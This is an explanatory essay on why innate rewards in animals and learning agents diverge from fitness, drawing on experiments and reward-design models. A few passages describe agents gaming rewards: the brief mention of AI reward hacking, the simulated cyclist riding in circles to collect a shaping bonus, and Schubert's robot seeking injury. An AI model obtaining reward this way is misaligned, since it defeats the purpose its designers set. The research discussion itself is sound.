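Innate signals of benefit can be false too. Saccharin, for example, tastes sweet but supplies no energy. In 1950 the psychologists Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby found that hungry rats still learned to go to the side of a T-shaped maze where they could drink a saccharin solution, and kept going there over many trials.

The result was hard to reconcile with Hull's theory that animals work to reduce bodily needs, because saccharin left the rats as hungry as before. The better explanation is that sweetness is itself an innate reward. Hull's theory could still account for the result if the rats had learned to like sweetness from their mothers' milk, but a learned liking should have faded when no food followed, and theirs did not.

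The false signal from an artificial sweetener can also affect the rest of the body. Nesse notes that a sweet taste can trigger the release of insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood, before any sugar arrives. This saves time after a sip of sugary lemonade, but after a sweetener it would lower blood sugar for no reason. Experiments in people have given mixed results on how often this happens. The gut also senses what an animal has swallowed, which can partly correct the false signal from the tongue.

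Someone trying to lose weight uses a sweetener because it lacks calories. Its taste still signals calories that aren't there, as it did for the rats, but here the false signal is of some use.

### Beetles on beer bottles

Chemists made saccharin and people bought it for its taste. An *evolutionary trap* can arise without such intention, when the environment changes and a cue that used to lead animals to a good choice now leads them to a bad one.

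In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles of the species *Julodimorpha bakewelli* in Western Australia try to mate with beer bottles. The males fly low over the ground looking for females, which are large, brown and shiny, with small dimples on their wing covers. The short beer bottles that drivers threw away by the roadside were also brown and shiny, with rows of small bumps near the base. Gwynne and Rentz put four of these bottles on open ground, and two attracted beetles within half an hour. In all, they saw six males mount a bottle and try to mate with it. The males stayed until someone pulled them off, and ants attacked one as he clung to the glass. A wine bottle of a different brown, without the bumps, attracted none.

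This experiment was very small, and it did not count how many offspring the males lost. But because mating with a bottle cannot produce young, the males' attraction to bottles almost certainly reduced the number they fathered.

The beetles' mistake also fits the smoke detector calculation, except that the risk is missing a benefit rather than suffering a harm. Inspecting a brown object takes a male little time, but ignoring a female could lose him a whole brood, so he should respond even to a fairly poor likeness. This worked as long as nearly everything brown, shiny and dimpled was a female. Within a few decades, the bottles made that less likely. A male who lands on a dead leaf soon notices his mistake, but a bottle keeps supplying the cues that make him stay.

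Human appetites may be a milder trap. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Darwinian Doctor* describes the craving for fat as an advantage when food was scarce and a problem now that food is plentiful. The craving clearly harms health, but whether it harms fitness is less clear because much of the resulting disease comes late in life, as it does with high blood pressure.

### Drugs and electrodes

Saccharin and beer bottles mislead an animal through its senses, while some drugs act directly on the brain. Heroin works on the receptors for the brain's own opioids, which make food more pleasant and ease pain. Cocaine leaves more dopamine between nerve cells. Dopamine makes an animal work harder for a reward, apparently without making the reward more pleasant.

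In a study reported in 1985, Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise let rats press a lever to inject themselves with cocaine or heroin at any time for 30 days. Ninety per cent of the rats on cocaine died, as did 36 per cent of those on heroin. The rats on cocaine also lost a lot of weight. The rats worked for a drug that was killing them, which is about as bad for fitness as a false signal can be.

However, the rats lived alone in cages with little else to do. In 2007 Magalie Lenoir and colleagues gave rats a choice between a dose of cocaine and a drink of water sweetened with saccharin. Ninety-four per cent preferred the saccharin, including rats that had taken cocaine before. A drug's appeal evidently depends on the alternatives, though saccharin is also a false signal because it tastes sweet but provides no calories.

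Electrical stimulation of the brain can reward an animal without any substance. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in the brains of rats and put each rat in a box with a lever that switched on a weak current. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region near the middle of the forebrain, pressed the lever repeatedly, one of them more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. When the researchers turned off the current, that rat almost stopped pressing.

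Olds and Milner showed that the current reinforced the behaviour, but not that it harmed the rats. Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy tested for harm in 1965 by giving rats one hour a day in which they could press one lever for food or another for the current. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, which helps to control hunger, spent so much of the hour pressing for the current that they began to starve. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, another part of the brain, went on eating enough.

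The rats may have pressed the lever heavily without feeling pleasure, since an animal can be driven to repeat something it does not enjoy. Either way, the current counts as a false reward signal. Sharper senses would not protect the animal, because the current bypasses them. AI researchers face a related problem, called reward hacking, in which a system obtains its reward without doing what its designer wanted.

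### Why should the alarm hurt?

The smoke detector argument explains why an alarm should be sensitive, but not why anyone should feel it. The rule *p* > *C*/*H* has no term for experience, and a real smoke detector follows it without suffering. A severed octopus arm pulls back from acid without any input from the brain. Animals could apparently have evolved to respond just as readily without feeling anything.

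Nesse replies that pain, nausea and anxiety are aversive "almost certainly because their aversiveness motivates escape and future avoidance". A reflex lifts a foot off a thorn, but it does not make the animal take another path tomorrow or rest even when it is hungry. *The evolution of personality disorders* likewise treats unpleasantness as essential to an alarm's usefulness, because it prompts defensive behaviour.

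A robot that learned only from pleasure, without any punishment, could end up seeking injury. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering quotes the computer scientist Len Schubert, who imagined such a robot. Its designer makes caring for an injured leg pleasant so that the robot will do it. Suppose each day of care gives a reward of 5 and the leg takes four days to heal. An injury then leads to a total reward of 20, so the robot will try to get hurt. Rewarding narrow escapes does not help, because the robot will then look for danger to escape from. The designer can remove the incentive by giving the injury itself a penalty of more than 20, but that reintroduces punishment.

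Schubert also considered raising every reward until none was negative. If a robot lives for exactly ten steps, adding 5 to each reward adds 50 to the total reward of every plan. The best plan stays the best, so the robot avoids injury as before. It would also still call for help when injured, which made Schubert doubt that the change had removed its pain at all.

So an alarm can change what an animal chooses and learns only if it makes injury count as worse than the alternatives. This is a strong reply to the view that a reflex would be enough. It does not fully answer the original objection, because the robot's numbers meet the same requirement and nobody has shown that the robot feels pain. The Reducing Suffering essay considers several other explanations, such as separate brain systems for reward and punishment, but its author remains "very confused".

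## Why rewarding fitness directly can produce less of it

The rats that worked for cocaine until they died and the beetles that tried to mate with bottles were responding to stand-ins for reproduction. People pursue stand-ins too. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) list food, prestige, body temperature, sex and a good view among the things people value for their own sake, and point out that people sacrifice offspring for some of them.

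If selection had made descendants the only reward, there would be no fitness gap, because such a *fitness-based reward* pays out exactly when fitness increases. But an animal that had to learn from this reward, or plan with a poor understanding of the world, would often leave fewer descendants than one that enjoyed food and sex.

### Births are rare, and the dead learn nothing

An animal tastes bitterness within a second of biting. A meal's effect on the number of its descendants may take years to appear, and by then the animal has eaten thousands of other meals.

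Births are also too rare to learn much from. Suppose a woman has a 20 per cent chance of giving birth in any year on one diet and a 25 per cent chance on another. She would need about 1,100 years on each diet to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Selection can act on the same difference because it works on thousands of animals over many generations, so a taste for the better diet can spread even though no individual could notice the benefit.

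Death is even harder to learn from, because a dead animal gets no feedback. Under a fitness-based reward, an animal that swallows a deadly berry gets zero reward even in its last moments, the same as it would for a harmless berry that doesn't lead to a birth that day.

The economist Arthur Robson (2001) modelled this shortage of information in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* He used a bandit problem, in which an individual chooses repeatedly among options with unknown odds, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. *Utility*, the quantity the individual acts to maximise, plays the part of reward. If utility reflects the expected number of offspring from each outcome, the individual can adapt quickly to any odds with a simple rule of thumb. For example, selection can make an animal value two fish above one, while the animal learns for itself which stream has fish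 this summer. If the animal were rewarded only for actual births, it would have far too few of them to learn which stream to choose.

### When it helps to enjoy eating

Even if births were frequent and immediate, a fitness-based reward might still do badly. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show this with an agent that makes only one decision and so cannot learn from the results. The agent does best by valuing only descendants if it fully understands the causes and odds in its world, but otherwise it does better by also valuing intermediate things such as food and sex.

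In their model, the agent comes across some food. If it eats, it survives to reproduce with probability *p*, and if it goes without, with probability *q*. Eating may be the worse choice, perhaps because a rival is guarding the food. The agent estimates both probabilities from whatever clues it has, and δ is its estimate of *p* − *q*. Success is worth 1 to the agent, and the act of eating is worth *y*, so it eats when

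*y* + δ > 0.

An agent with *y* = 0 cares only about success. If its estimates are sound, this is the best value of *y*, because the agent then eats whenever eating really does improve its chances. If its estimates are faulty, the best *y* satisfies

E[*p* − *q* | δ = −*y*] = 0.

The pleasure of eating should be just large enough to make the true average advantage of eating zero in the cases where the agent cannot decide.

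In one example, the agent sees *p* exactly, and *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The true *q* is always 1/3, but the agent's guess at *q* is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The true advantage of eating then averages 1/6 + δ/2. This is zero at δ = −1/3, so the best *y* is 1/3. The table compares this agent's chance of success with that of an agent that knows *q*.

| | Values only success | Also enjoys eating (*y* = 1/3) |
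|---|---|---|
| **Knows that *q* is 1/3** | 55.6% | 50.0% |
| **Guesses *q* at random** | 50.0% | 52.5% |

The pleasure of eating helps the ignorant agent by making up for some of its bad guesses, but it harms the well-informed agent, which now eats no matter how dangerous the food is.

The ignorant agent here is too optimistic about going without food because its guesses average 1/2. But Samuelson and Swinkels give another example in which the agent estimates both probabilities correctly on average and still does better with a slight distaste for the option. A small change in *y* alters only close decisions, so the agent's errors in those decisions determine the best *y*.

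An action can therefore be important without being pleasant in itself. If an animal enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it, courtship needs no reward of its own. But where an animal's judgement is nearly useless, the innate signal should be hard to overrule. People rarely have a good reason not to blink, for example, and they can stop themselves for only a few seconds.

### Why selection does not supply the missing knowledge

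Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection shapes an agent's reward, rather than only improving its beliefs, because a taste for a food is much easier to evolve than an understanding of why the food is good. If animals that like carrots slightly more have slightly more young, the liking spreads, however complicated the reasons carrots help. To build in knowledge of vitamin A, selection would have to produce a brain that represented the vitamin, its effects on the body and their effects on reproduction.

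The model represents this difficulty by giving the agent a single rule for turning every clue into a probability. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that this is unrealistic, since real animals treat some clues as more reliable than others. Their conclusion still holds as long as an animal has fewer rules than kinds of situation. Some errors will then remain, and it would be a coincidence if they cancelled out in every close decision. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect some innate pleasures and fears, but we cannot predict how strong any one of them will be without measuring the errors animals make.

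It does help explain some fears that look irrational. Suppose a snake-infested swamp kills a traveller on one crossing in 1,000 and gives no sign of danger on the other 999. Eating a poisonous mushroom is twice as deadly, killing two people in 1,000, but it makes the others very sick. Someone who wrongly believes the mushroom is safe will almost certainly get sick and stop after eating one, so their total risk of death is 0.2 per cent. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe will keep crossing it, and their chance of dying within 1,000 crossings is 63 per cent. An innate fear of snakes is more useful than one of mushrooms, because people who are wrong about mushrooms usually survive and learn from the mistake.

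The same reasoning may explain temptation. A hunter often has good evidence about whether today's hunt is too dangerous, but poor evidence about whether a famine is coming. The pleasure of meat should therefore override the hunter's judgement more when the meat is within reach than before a hunt. In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, the best push towards eating is three times as strong for food within reach as for food that isn't. Selection could produce this difference by making it unpleasant to leave visible food uneaten, so someone who puts cashews away to avoid eating them may be coping with a useful adaptation.

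### Signals with a limited range

In 2007 the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker suggested another reason reward should not simply track fitness. They assumed that happiness has a floor and a ceiling, and that people cannot tell two options apart if the difference in happiness between them is too small.

Suppose an animal's reward is its expected number of descendants, from 0 to 10, and the animal can distinguish 100 levels of reward. Each level then covers a tenth of a descendant. A handful of berries might add only a thousandth, so a bush with berries would feel no more rewarding than a bare one. If the same 100 levels covered only the amounts of food the animal might find that afternoon, it could easily tell the two bushes apart.

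In Rayo and Becker's model, the best signal is most sensitive around the outcome the person can expect, so it has to shift when expectations change. A harvest that delights a farmer after a drought may disappoint the same farmer after several good years. But a person who foresaw that the pleasure would fade might not bother to work for it. *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) argues that selection may have reduced this problem by separating the utility that guides a choice from the utility the person later experiences. Psychologists do find that people routinely overestimate how much they will enjoy what they choose.

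### The optimal reward function

These economic models leave out most of what an animal learns during its life. Singh and colleagues put learning at the centre. They define the *optimal reward function*, written *r*\*, as the one that leads a given learner to the highest expected fitness:

*r*\* = arg max E[*F*(*h*)], taken over all *r* in *R*.

*R* is the set of reward functions under consideration. To score one of them, *r*, we give it to the learner at birth and put the learner in an environment drawn at random from those it might face. The learner spends its whole life trying to get as much reward as it can. Its history *h* records everything it observed and did, and *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that life. E[*F*(*h*)] is the average fitness over many lives and environments, and "arg max" gives the reward function with the highest average.

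The definition contains two searches, one inside the other. During its life, the learner searches for behaviour that brings more reward. Evolution, or a computer program standing in for it, searches for reward functions that make such learners fitter.

The search for a good reward function and each animal's own learning pick up different regularities. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) illustrates this with a simulated animal on a 6 by 6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating added to its fitness, but it could not eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best fitness-based reward made thirst unpleasant. The reward function could include the need for water because that need was the same in every environment, but each animal had to learn where its water was because the location varied.

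The best penalty for thirst was small, at 0.04 per step. Larger penalties kept the animal better supplied with water but left it too little time to eat.

Singh and colleagues found these rewards by exhaustive search, which becomes impractical when there are many possibilities. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) approached the same task with genetic programming, which repeatedly mutates and selects small computer programs. This method found a slightly better reward function than the exhaustive search, which had tried only a coarse set of values.

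### A bird, three corridors and a hidden worm

In an even smaller world, a simulated bird lives on a 3 by 3 grid whose rows are three corridors. Walls separate the corridors except in the left-hand column, where the bird can cross between them. A worm sits at the right-hand end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only when standing on the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms the bird eats in a life of 10,000 steps.

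The bird counts how often each action has led from one observed situation to another, and uses the counts to estimate probabilities. At every step it works out the best plan according to these estimates and takes the plan's first action. It wrongly assumes that what it can observe now tells it everything relevant about the future. The best clue to the worm's position is which corridors the bird has checked since its last meal, and it keeps no record of that.

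The reward has two parts:

*r* = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/*c*).

Here *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second part is a novelty bonus, which is 0 if the bird last did this one step ago, 0.5 if it was two steps ago and 0.99 if it was 100 steps ago. The fitness-based reward has β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0. The table gives averages over 200 randomly generated environments.

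| Reward | Weight on eating (β₁) | Weight on novelty (β₂) | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (the bird acts at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating ate about one worm in its life, far fewer than a bird that wandered at random.

The bird's first meal trapped it. Before then, all its plans looked equally good, so it moved at random until it happened to eat a worm at the end of one corridor. It then estimated from its counts that this spot sometimes has food. Each time it went back and found nothing, the estimated chance fell, perhaps from 1 in 2 to 1 in 3 and then 1 in 4, but never reached zero. The other corridors had never yielded food, so the old spot always looked better. Because a new worm never appears where the last one was, that spot would stay empty until the bird ate somewhere else.

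The novelty bonus gets the bird out of the corridor. The reward for visiting the other corridors grows the longer the bird neglects them, so it keeps going back to them. This bird's beliefs are just as wrong, but the bonus outweighs them. It still needs some reward for eating, because otherwise it would eat a worm only when eating happened to be novel.

The experiment is somewhat unfair to the fitness-based reward. This bird always took the action it rated highest. Engineers often make a learner act at random now and then, which would eventually have freed the bird from the corridor. Singh and colleagues also chose the novelty bonus because they expected it to help, so their search only had to find how much weight to give it.

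### Playing with boxes before there is food

Another of their experiments avoids the first of these problems. Two boxes stand in corners of a 6 by 6 grid, and a closed box always contains food. When the agent opens a box, it has one step to eat before the food escapes. An open box has a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step. The agents sometimes acted at random, and for each reward function the researchers used the best of several rates.

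The best of about 54,000 reward functions still beat the best fitness-based one. The best function gave the agent some reward for opening a box as well as for eating. With the fitness-based reward, the agent tended to stay beside one box and wait for it to close. With the best reward, it ran back and forth between the two boxes, which in most environments took less time than waiting.

In a second version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did in that time could add to its fitness. The agent with the best reward opened boxes anyway, as a young animal might play, and already knew how to reach and open them when the food arrived. The agent with the fitness-based reward had to start learning then. Some reward functions, however, rewarded opening boxes so strongly that the agent did not take the time to eat.

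### How much the learner's limits matter

The optimal reward function can never do worse than the fitness-based one, because *R*, the set of reward functions being searched, includes the fitness-based one, and the search will choose it if nothing better exists. This guarantee follows from how the search is set up, so we learn nothing about animals or machines from it. It holds only if the search finds the true optimum and the agent lives in environments like those used in the search. For example, the jewel beetles' attraction to brown, shiny objects worked well until their environment came to include beer bottles.

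How much another reward can improve on the fitness-based one depends on the learner. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) returned to the three corridors but let the bird see the worm. They limited how many steps ahead it could plan, from 0 to 9, and searched for the best reward at each limit. At 0 steps, the bird acted at random whatever its reward. At 8 or more, it could always see how to reach the worm, and no reward did better than the fitness-based one. Between these extremes, the best reward helped, in some cases as much as planning two steps further ahead.

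They also compared the bird that could not see the worm with one that kept track of the corridors it had already checked. Over 200,000 steps, the forgetful bird with the best reward ate 7.5 worms per 100 steps, almost twice its rate in the shorter lives, while the bird with the better memory ate 11.5. A good reward made up for much of the forgetfulness, but a better memory would have helped more.

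Different limits call for different rewards. In another world, a dark room occupied two squares that the bird could not tell apart. With the fitness-based reward, the bird kept entering and leaving on the same side, because it estimated some chance of coming out on the other. The best reward included a penalty for being where its predictions often failed, rather like anxiety. With this reward, the bird took the long way round and ate 9.0 worms per 100 steps instead of 1.4. The same reward worked almost as well in a world with a powerful fan instead of the dark room, so its benefit was not limited to one map.

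A short life can also limit an agent, and can even reverse what the best reward function favours. Sorg's *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011) describes an agent that can eat worms, worth 0.04 each, or use them as bait to catch fish, worth 1 each, but needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. For lives of between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward function made fish unpleasant and worms very pleasant, which stopped the agent from spending time learning a skill it could not use for long. For lives of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward function favoured fish and punished eating worms, so that the agent would not eat its bait on the way to the water.

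In the shorter lives, anyone who inferred the agent's fitness from its reward would wrongly conclude that fish were bad for it. Similarly, an animal's innate dislike of something may reflect how hard that thing is to learn to use, as well as how harmful it is.

### Why shaping rewards cannot do the same work

Engineers often add extra rewards to help an agent learn. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal by giving it a small bonus for riding toward it. Unless they also punished it for riding away, it rode in circles and collected the bonus on every lap.

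Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid such mistakes. The designer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which might be higher nearer the goal. When the agent moves from *s*ₜ to *s*ₜ₊₁, the designer adds the *shaping reward*

γΦ(*s*ₜ₊₁) − Φ(*s*ₜ).

Over a long life these additions almost all cancel. The first step adds γΦ(*s*₁) and the second, after discounting, subtracts it. Over an endless future the discounted sum is −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every plan from that point gains or loses the same amount, so riding in circles earns no extra reward and the best plan stays the best.

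Shaping rewards can make learning much faster, which may be all that a capable learner needs. But they cannot correct a learner whose highest-rated plan is bad. The bird in the three corridors already follows the plan its estimates rate highest, which is to keep returning to the empty spot. That plan will still rank highest whatever potential the designer gives to the situations the bird can observe, so the bird will still eat about one worm. The novelty bonus works because it changes which plan ranks highest.

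The effect of a shaping reward also wears off. Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that, for a large class of learners, adding one is equivalent to starting the learner with different value estimates, which experience then overwrites. In the world where the boxes stay empty for 10,000 steps, a shaping reward for opening them could give the agent a head start. But as the agent learned that opening boxes led to nothing, it might stop opening them before the food arrived.

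## Rewards that evolved in simulated populations

Researchers found the best rewards for the bird and for the agent with the boxes by scoring every candidate by its fitness. Nothing in nature scores rewards this way, so other researchers have let simulated animals live, breed and die, and then looked at the rewards that the survivors had inherited.

In most of these simulations, each agent inherits an evaluator, which stays the same for life while the agent learns which actions bring more reward. Its offspring inherit the evaluator with small random mutations, but nothing the parent has learned. Evaluators that lead agents to learn useful behaviour therefore tend to spread.

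### Ackley and Littman's grid world

Ackley and Littman introduced this design in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1992). They gave each agent two small neural networks, which are programs that convert one list of numbers into another using adjustable numbers called weights. The action network determined where the agent moved, and the evaluation network scored the agent's situation. Agents inherited the weights of both networks, but learning could change only the action network's weights.

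The agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Their reward was the change in the evaluation network's score since the previous step. A rise made an agent more likely to repeat its last action in a similar situation, and a fall made it less likely. An agent whose network gave high scores to nearby plants would therefore be rewarded for each step towards one, even before eating it.

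Ackley and Littman found that populations that both evolved and learned outlived populations that did only one of these or neither, but they reported no statistical tests and left out many of their settings. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) chose their own values for the missing settings and ran 4,000 trials of each kind of population. A trial ended when the last agent died, or after 2,000 steps if some were still alive.

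| Population | Average survival (steps) |
|---|---|
| Evolves and learns | 1,075 |
| Learns only | 1,015 |
| Neither (fixed random networks) | 905 |
| Moves at random | 864 |
| Evolves only | 837 |

As in the original result, populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest, followed by those that only learned, but the gap was only about 60 steps. Populations that evolved without learning died out slightly sooner than those that moved at random. Selection may need more than 2,000 steps to improve an evaluator much. The kind of learner made a bigger difference than evolution did. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of rules, populations that evolved and learned lasted 1,277 steps on average.

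Batali and Grundy had raised another objection thirty years earlier. Ackley and Littman's evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs. In that world, these two quantities determined which agents died and which reproduced, so an evaluator could be nearly right just by passing them on.

### Evaluators that are wrong in useful ways

Batali and Grundy therefore built worlds in which no single input revealed a situation's effect on fitness. Each world had 16 situations, numbered 0 to 15, and four possible actions. Every action led to a new situation, which added 1 to the agent's fitness, subtracted 1 or made no difference. The agent saw only the situation's number, in binary, and was never told how the situation changed its fitness.

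Each population had 60 agents and started with random networks. After every action, the agent's inherited evaluator scored the new situation from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 trained the agent to repeat the action, and any other score trained it, more weakly, to do something else. Agents with higher average fitness were more likely to become parents, and their offspring inherited the starting weights of both networks, with mutations.

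The table compares these learners with agents that acted on instinct alone. It gives averages over ten runs, after 200 generations. The last column is the correlation between the learners' evaluators and the real effects on fitness, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| World | Fitness, instinct only | Fitness, 100 rounds of learning | Correlation of evaluator with fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
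| Count-flip | 0.69 | 0.60 | about 0.25 |
| Mod-inc | 0.45 | 0.46 | about 0.4 |
| Small-world | 0.44 | 0.58 | just over 0.7 |

Learning clearly helped only in small-world. There it was fairly easy to tell good situations from bad ones and to predict where an action would lead, but harder to work out the best action directly. Selection could handle the first task, and learning could handle the second. In the other two worlds, splitting the problem this way did not make it easier. In all three worlds, learners also lost fitness through the mistakes they made while learning.

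Even in small-world, the correlation rose only to just over 0.7. Giving the agents five times as long to learn raised their fitness to 0.63 but did not make their evaluators more accurate.

Some of the remaining errors were useful. From situation 12, two of the four actions lead to situation 13, which lowers fitness by one point. The other two lead to 14 and 15, which are neutral. One agent's evaluator gave 13 a score of 0.005 and 15 a score of 0, but it gave 14 a score of 0.745, as if 14 were good for fitness. Before learning, this agent usually went from 12 to the harmful 13. Because of the false score, it learned to go to 14 instead.

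An accurate evaluator might have scored situations 14 and 15 at 0.5, halfway between good and bad. But this learner counts only scores above 0.5 as successes, so it would have treated every move from situation 12 as a failure and would not have learned to prefer a harmless one. The evaluator's error made up for the learner's crude method, much as the novelty bonus made up for the bird's poor memory.

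Batali and Grundy conclude that a distorted evaluator can have advantages over an accurate one. But they base this on a close look at individual agents, and did not test the same learners with a perfectly accurate evaluator. Some of the errors may therefore have been harmless rather than helpful.

An agent of another type made errors that certainly look harmless. It learned to predict the next situation, and it chose the action whose predicted result its evaluator scored highest. The evaluator gave very low scores to situations 0 and 4, although both are good for fitness, so these count as misses in the terms of the earlier table. But the agent never predicted a situation below 8, so the misses had no effect. For example, when an action led from situation 1 to situation 4, the agent wrongly predicted situation 8. Situation 8 is as good for fitness as 4, and the evaluator scored it fairly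 highly, so the agent still chose the right action. A signal that looks inaccurate by itself may work well with the rest of the animal.

Instinct also affected how accurate the evaluators became. Over the generations, behaviour that agents first had to learn became largely innate. In one run, untrained agents in generation 400 did better than agents in generation 20 did after 100 rounds of learning. When Batali and Grundy gave every newborn random starting behaviour, fitness fell. But in one type of agent the evaluators became more accurate, because newborns now had to learn everything and a bad evaluator did more damage. If animals are similar, their innate signals should be most accurate where the animals depend most on learning.

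### Food, effort and poison

Batali and Grundy calculated each agent's fitness and used it to choose parents, but the simulation in Kanagawa and Doya's *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) has no fitness score. Its agents are discs that push themselves around a walled area and eat food by touching it. Food adds energy, while moving and staying alive use it up. At every step, an agent has a small chance of dying, which rises as it ages or runs low on energy, and a small chance of having a child, which rises with its energy. The parent gives 40 per cent of its energy to the child.

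The reward depends on two inherited weights:

*r* = *w*₁ × (food eaten) + 0.01 × *w*₂ × (force used to move).

Both weights start close to 0, can range from −10 to 10 and mutate at every birth. A newborn inherits the weights but no behaviour, so it has to learn to find food.

Each simulation lasted about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations. Kanagawa and Doya ran five in the standard environment. The weight on food became positive in almost all agents in every run, and was usually above 4. Mutation alone would have scattered the weights in all directions, so selection had evidently favoured agents that were rewarded for eating.

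The weight on movement became slightly negative in three runs, like mild fatigue, and strongly positive in the other two. At full power, moving uses more than twice as much energy as the agent needs to stay alive, so a strong liking for it looks like a mistake. Kanagawa and Doya guess that it helps newborns by rewarding them for moving before they have found any food. Because it could hinder adults that already know how to forage, Kanagawa and Doya suggest that future simulations let rewards change with age.

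Another of Kanagawa and Doya's results does not fit this guess very well. When the food kept shifting from corner to corner, the weight on movement was mostly negative in all five runs, although exploring should be especially useful in that environment. They argue that agents there depend more on learning, which favours rewards that save energy.

The result may also depend on how much energy movement uses. Kanagawa and Doya set their agents' energy use so that none of ten test populations died out. When they doubled the energy used for movement, all ten died out. A strong liking for exertion might not last in a world where fewer agents had enough energy for it.

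In a smaller area with the same supply of food, the weight on food was only slightly positive and the weight on movement had no clear tendency. Food was so easy to find that agents with little interest in it still ate enough, though they would have starved without it. A weak innate reward for something may therefore mean only that nearly every animal gets enough of it, not that it is unimportant.

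Another environment also contained poisonous food, which took energy away. The agents could tell it apart from normal food, and the weight on its reward could evolve independently. In most runs this weight became positive, meaning that the agents found the poisonous food rewarding. This differs from Heylighen's example of sweet, poisonous fruit, which fools an animal that cannot taste the poison. The agents survived because they found normal food more rewarding.

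Rewards for a poor food, with a fifth of the normal energy, also ranged widely from negative to positive. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that selection keeps the most important reward stable while lesser ones drift. An aversion to poor food might be useful if it keeps an agent looking for something better. A liking for poison is harder to explain this way, but with so few runs we can't tell whether it had some hidden use or selection had been too weak to remove it.

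### Fear, and other ways to inherit a reward

*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) adds predators to a simulation of this kind. The prey can evolve separate rewards for seeing predators and for seeing other prey. They commonly evolved a negative reward for seeing predators, which resembles fear, and it was stronger when the predators were better hunters. Scarcer food had little effect on this reward, because it made survival harder for the predators too.

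In some cases, however, the prey evolved positive rewards for seeing both predators and other prey. The reward for seeing other prey drew them into groups. Their rewards together were good enough for them to persist, even though the reward for seeing predators looks badly adapted on its own.

In all of these populations, a parent's experience has no effect on its children's rewards. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2024) removed this restriction. Each simulated animal inherits from its mother a set of reward weights and an expectation of how much reward each will bring. When it becomes a parent, it passes on versions of both that it has revised based on its own experience. The population stopped a harmful behaviour that its rewards had at first encouraged.

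This is quicker than waiting for a helpful mutation. Genes do not normally work this way. Culture is a closer parallel, since human parents can warn their children about a berry that once made them ill.

In *Habitats* (2026), an AI model creates the new reward functions. It is told to study a report on the population, choose up to three parents for each new function or start from scratch, and explain its choice. This could find good rewards for machines faster, but it is less useful as a model of nature, because natural selection has no planner that reads the results and decides what to try next.

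### A reward that counts copies of genes

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, did not wait for a reward to evolve. They wrote one that was meant to match fitness. At every step, agent *i* receives

*r* = Σ *k*(*i*, *j*), added up over all living agents *j*,

where *k*(*i*, *j*) is the proportion of their genes that *i* and *j* have in common. Suppose an agent has one child with half its genes and nobody else alive shares any. It receives 1 for itself and 0.5 for the child, or 1.5 per step.

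At its last step, the agent receives the discounted total of the rewards for all the steps after its death. If two complete copies of its genes will always be alive and γ is 0.9, this final reward is 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20. The agent can therefore learn from the consequences of its death, which no animal can do. Abrantes and colleagues say that their reward is "given by God", because only a simulator could know every agent's genes and what happens after each death. In practice, they estimate the final reward from the learned values of the surviving relatives.

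They tried this reward in a world where agents gather food, attack one another and reproduce by making exact copies of themselves. The agents' behaviour went through four stages:

1. They learned to survive and to attack every agent they met.
2. They became good enough at finding food to reproduce. They then met their own relatives more often, and attacked them too.
3. They learned to recognise relatives and spare them, and their average lifespan reached its peak.
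4. Old agents that could no longer reproduce began to let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on some of their stored food.

In the last stage the population grew even though its members lived shorter lives. As with the salmon, survival gave way to reproduction.

This success is consistent with the earlier finding that rewarding fitness directly can produce less of it. The bird had very little to learn from because it was rewarded only for eating, whereas these agents receive a reward at every step. For the four stages, Abrantes and colleagues used an even denser version of this reward. The agents' inputs also include family size, population size and their kinship with each neighbour, so Batali and Grundy's objection to supplying health and energy applies more strongly here.

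Abrantes and colleagues also trained families with an evolutionary algorithm that adjusted behaviour directly, with no learning during life. When they put the best two families from each method into the same world, the families with the gene-counting reward quickly drove the others to extinction. But Abrantes and colleagues acknowledge that the evolutionary algorithm was not designed for worlds in which several populations adapt to one another. The contest also did not include agents with evolved rewards. They claim only that their reward always favours fitness, and do not guarantee that it is the best one to learn from.

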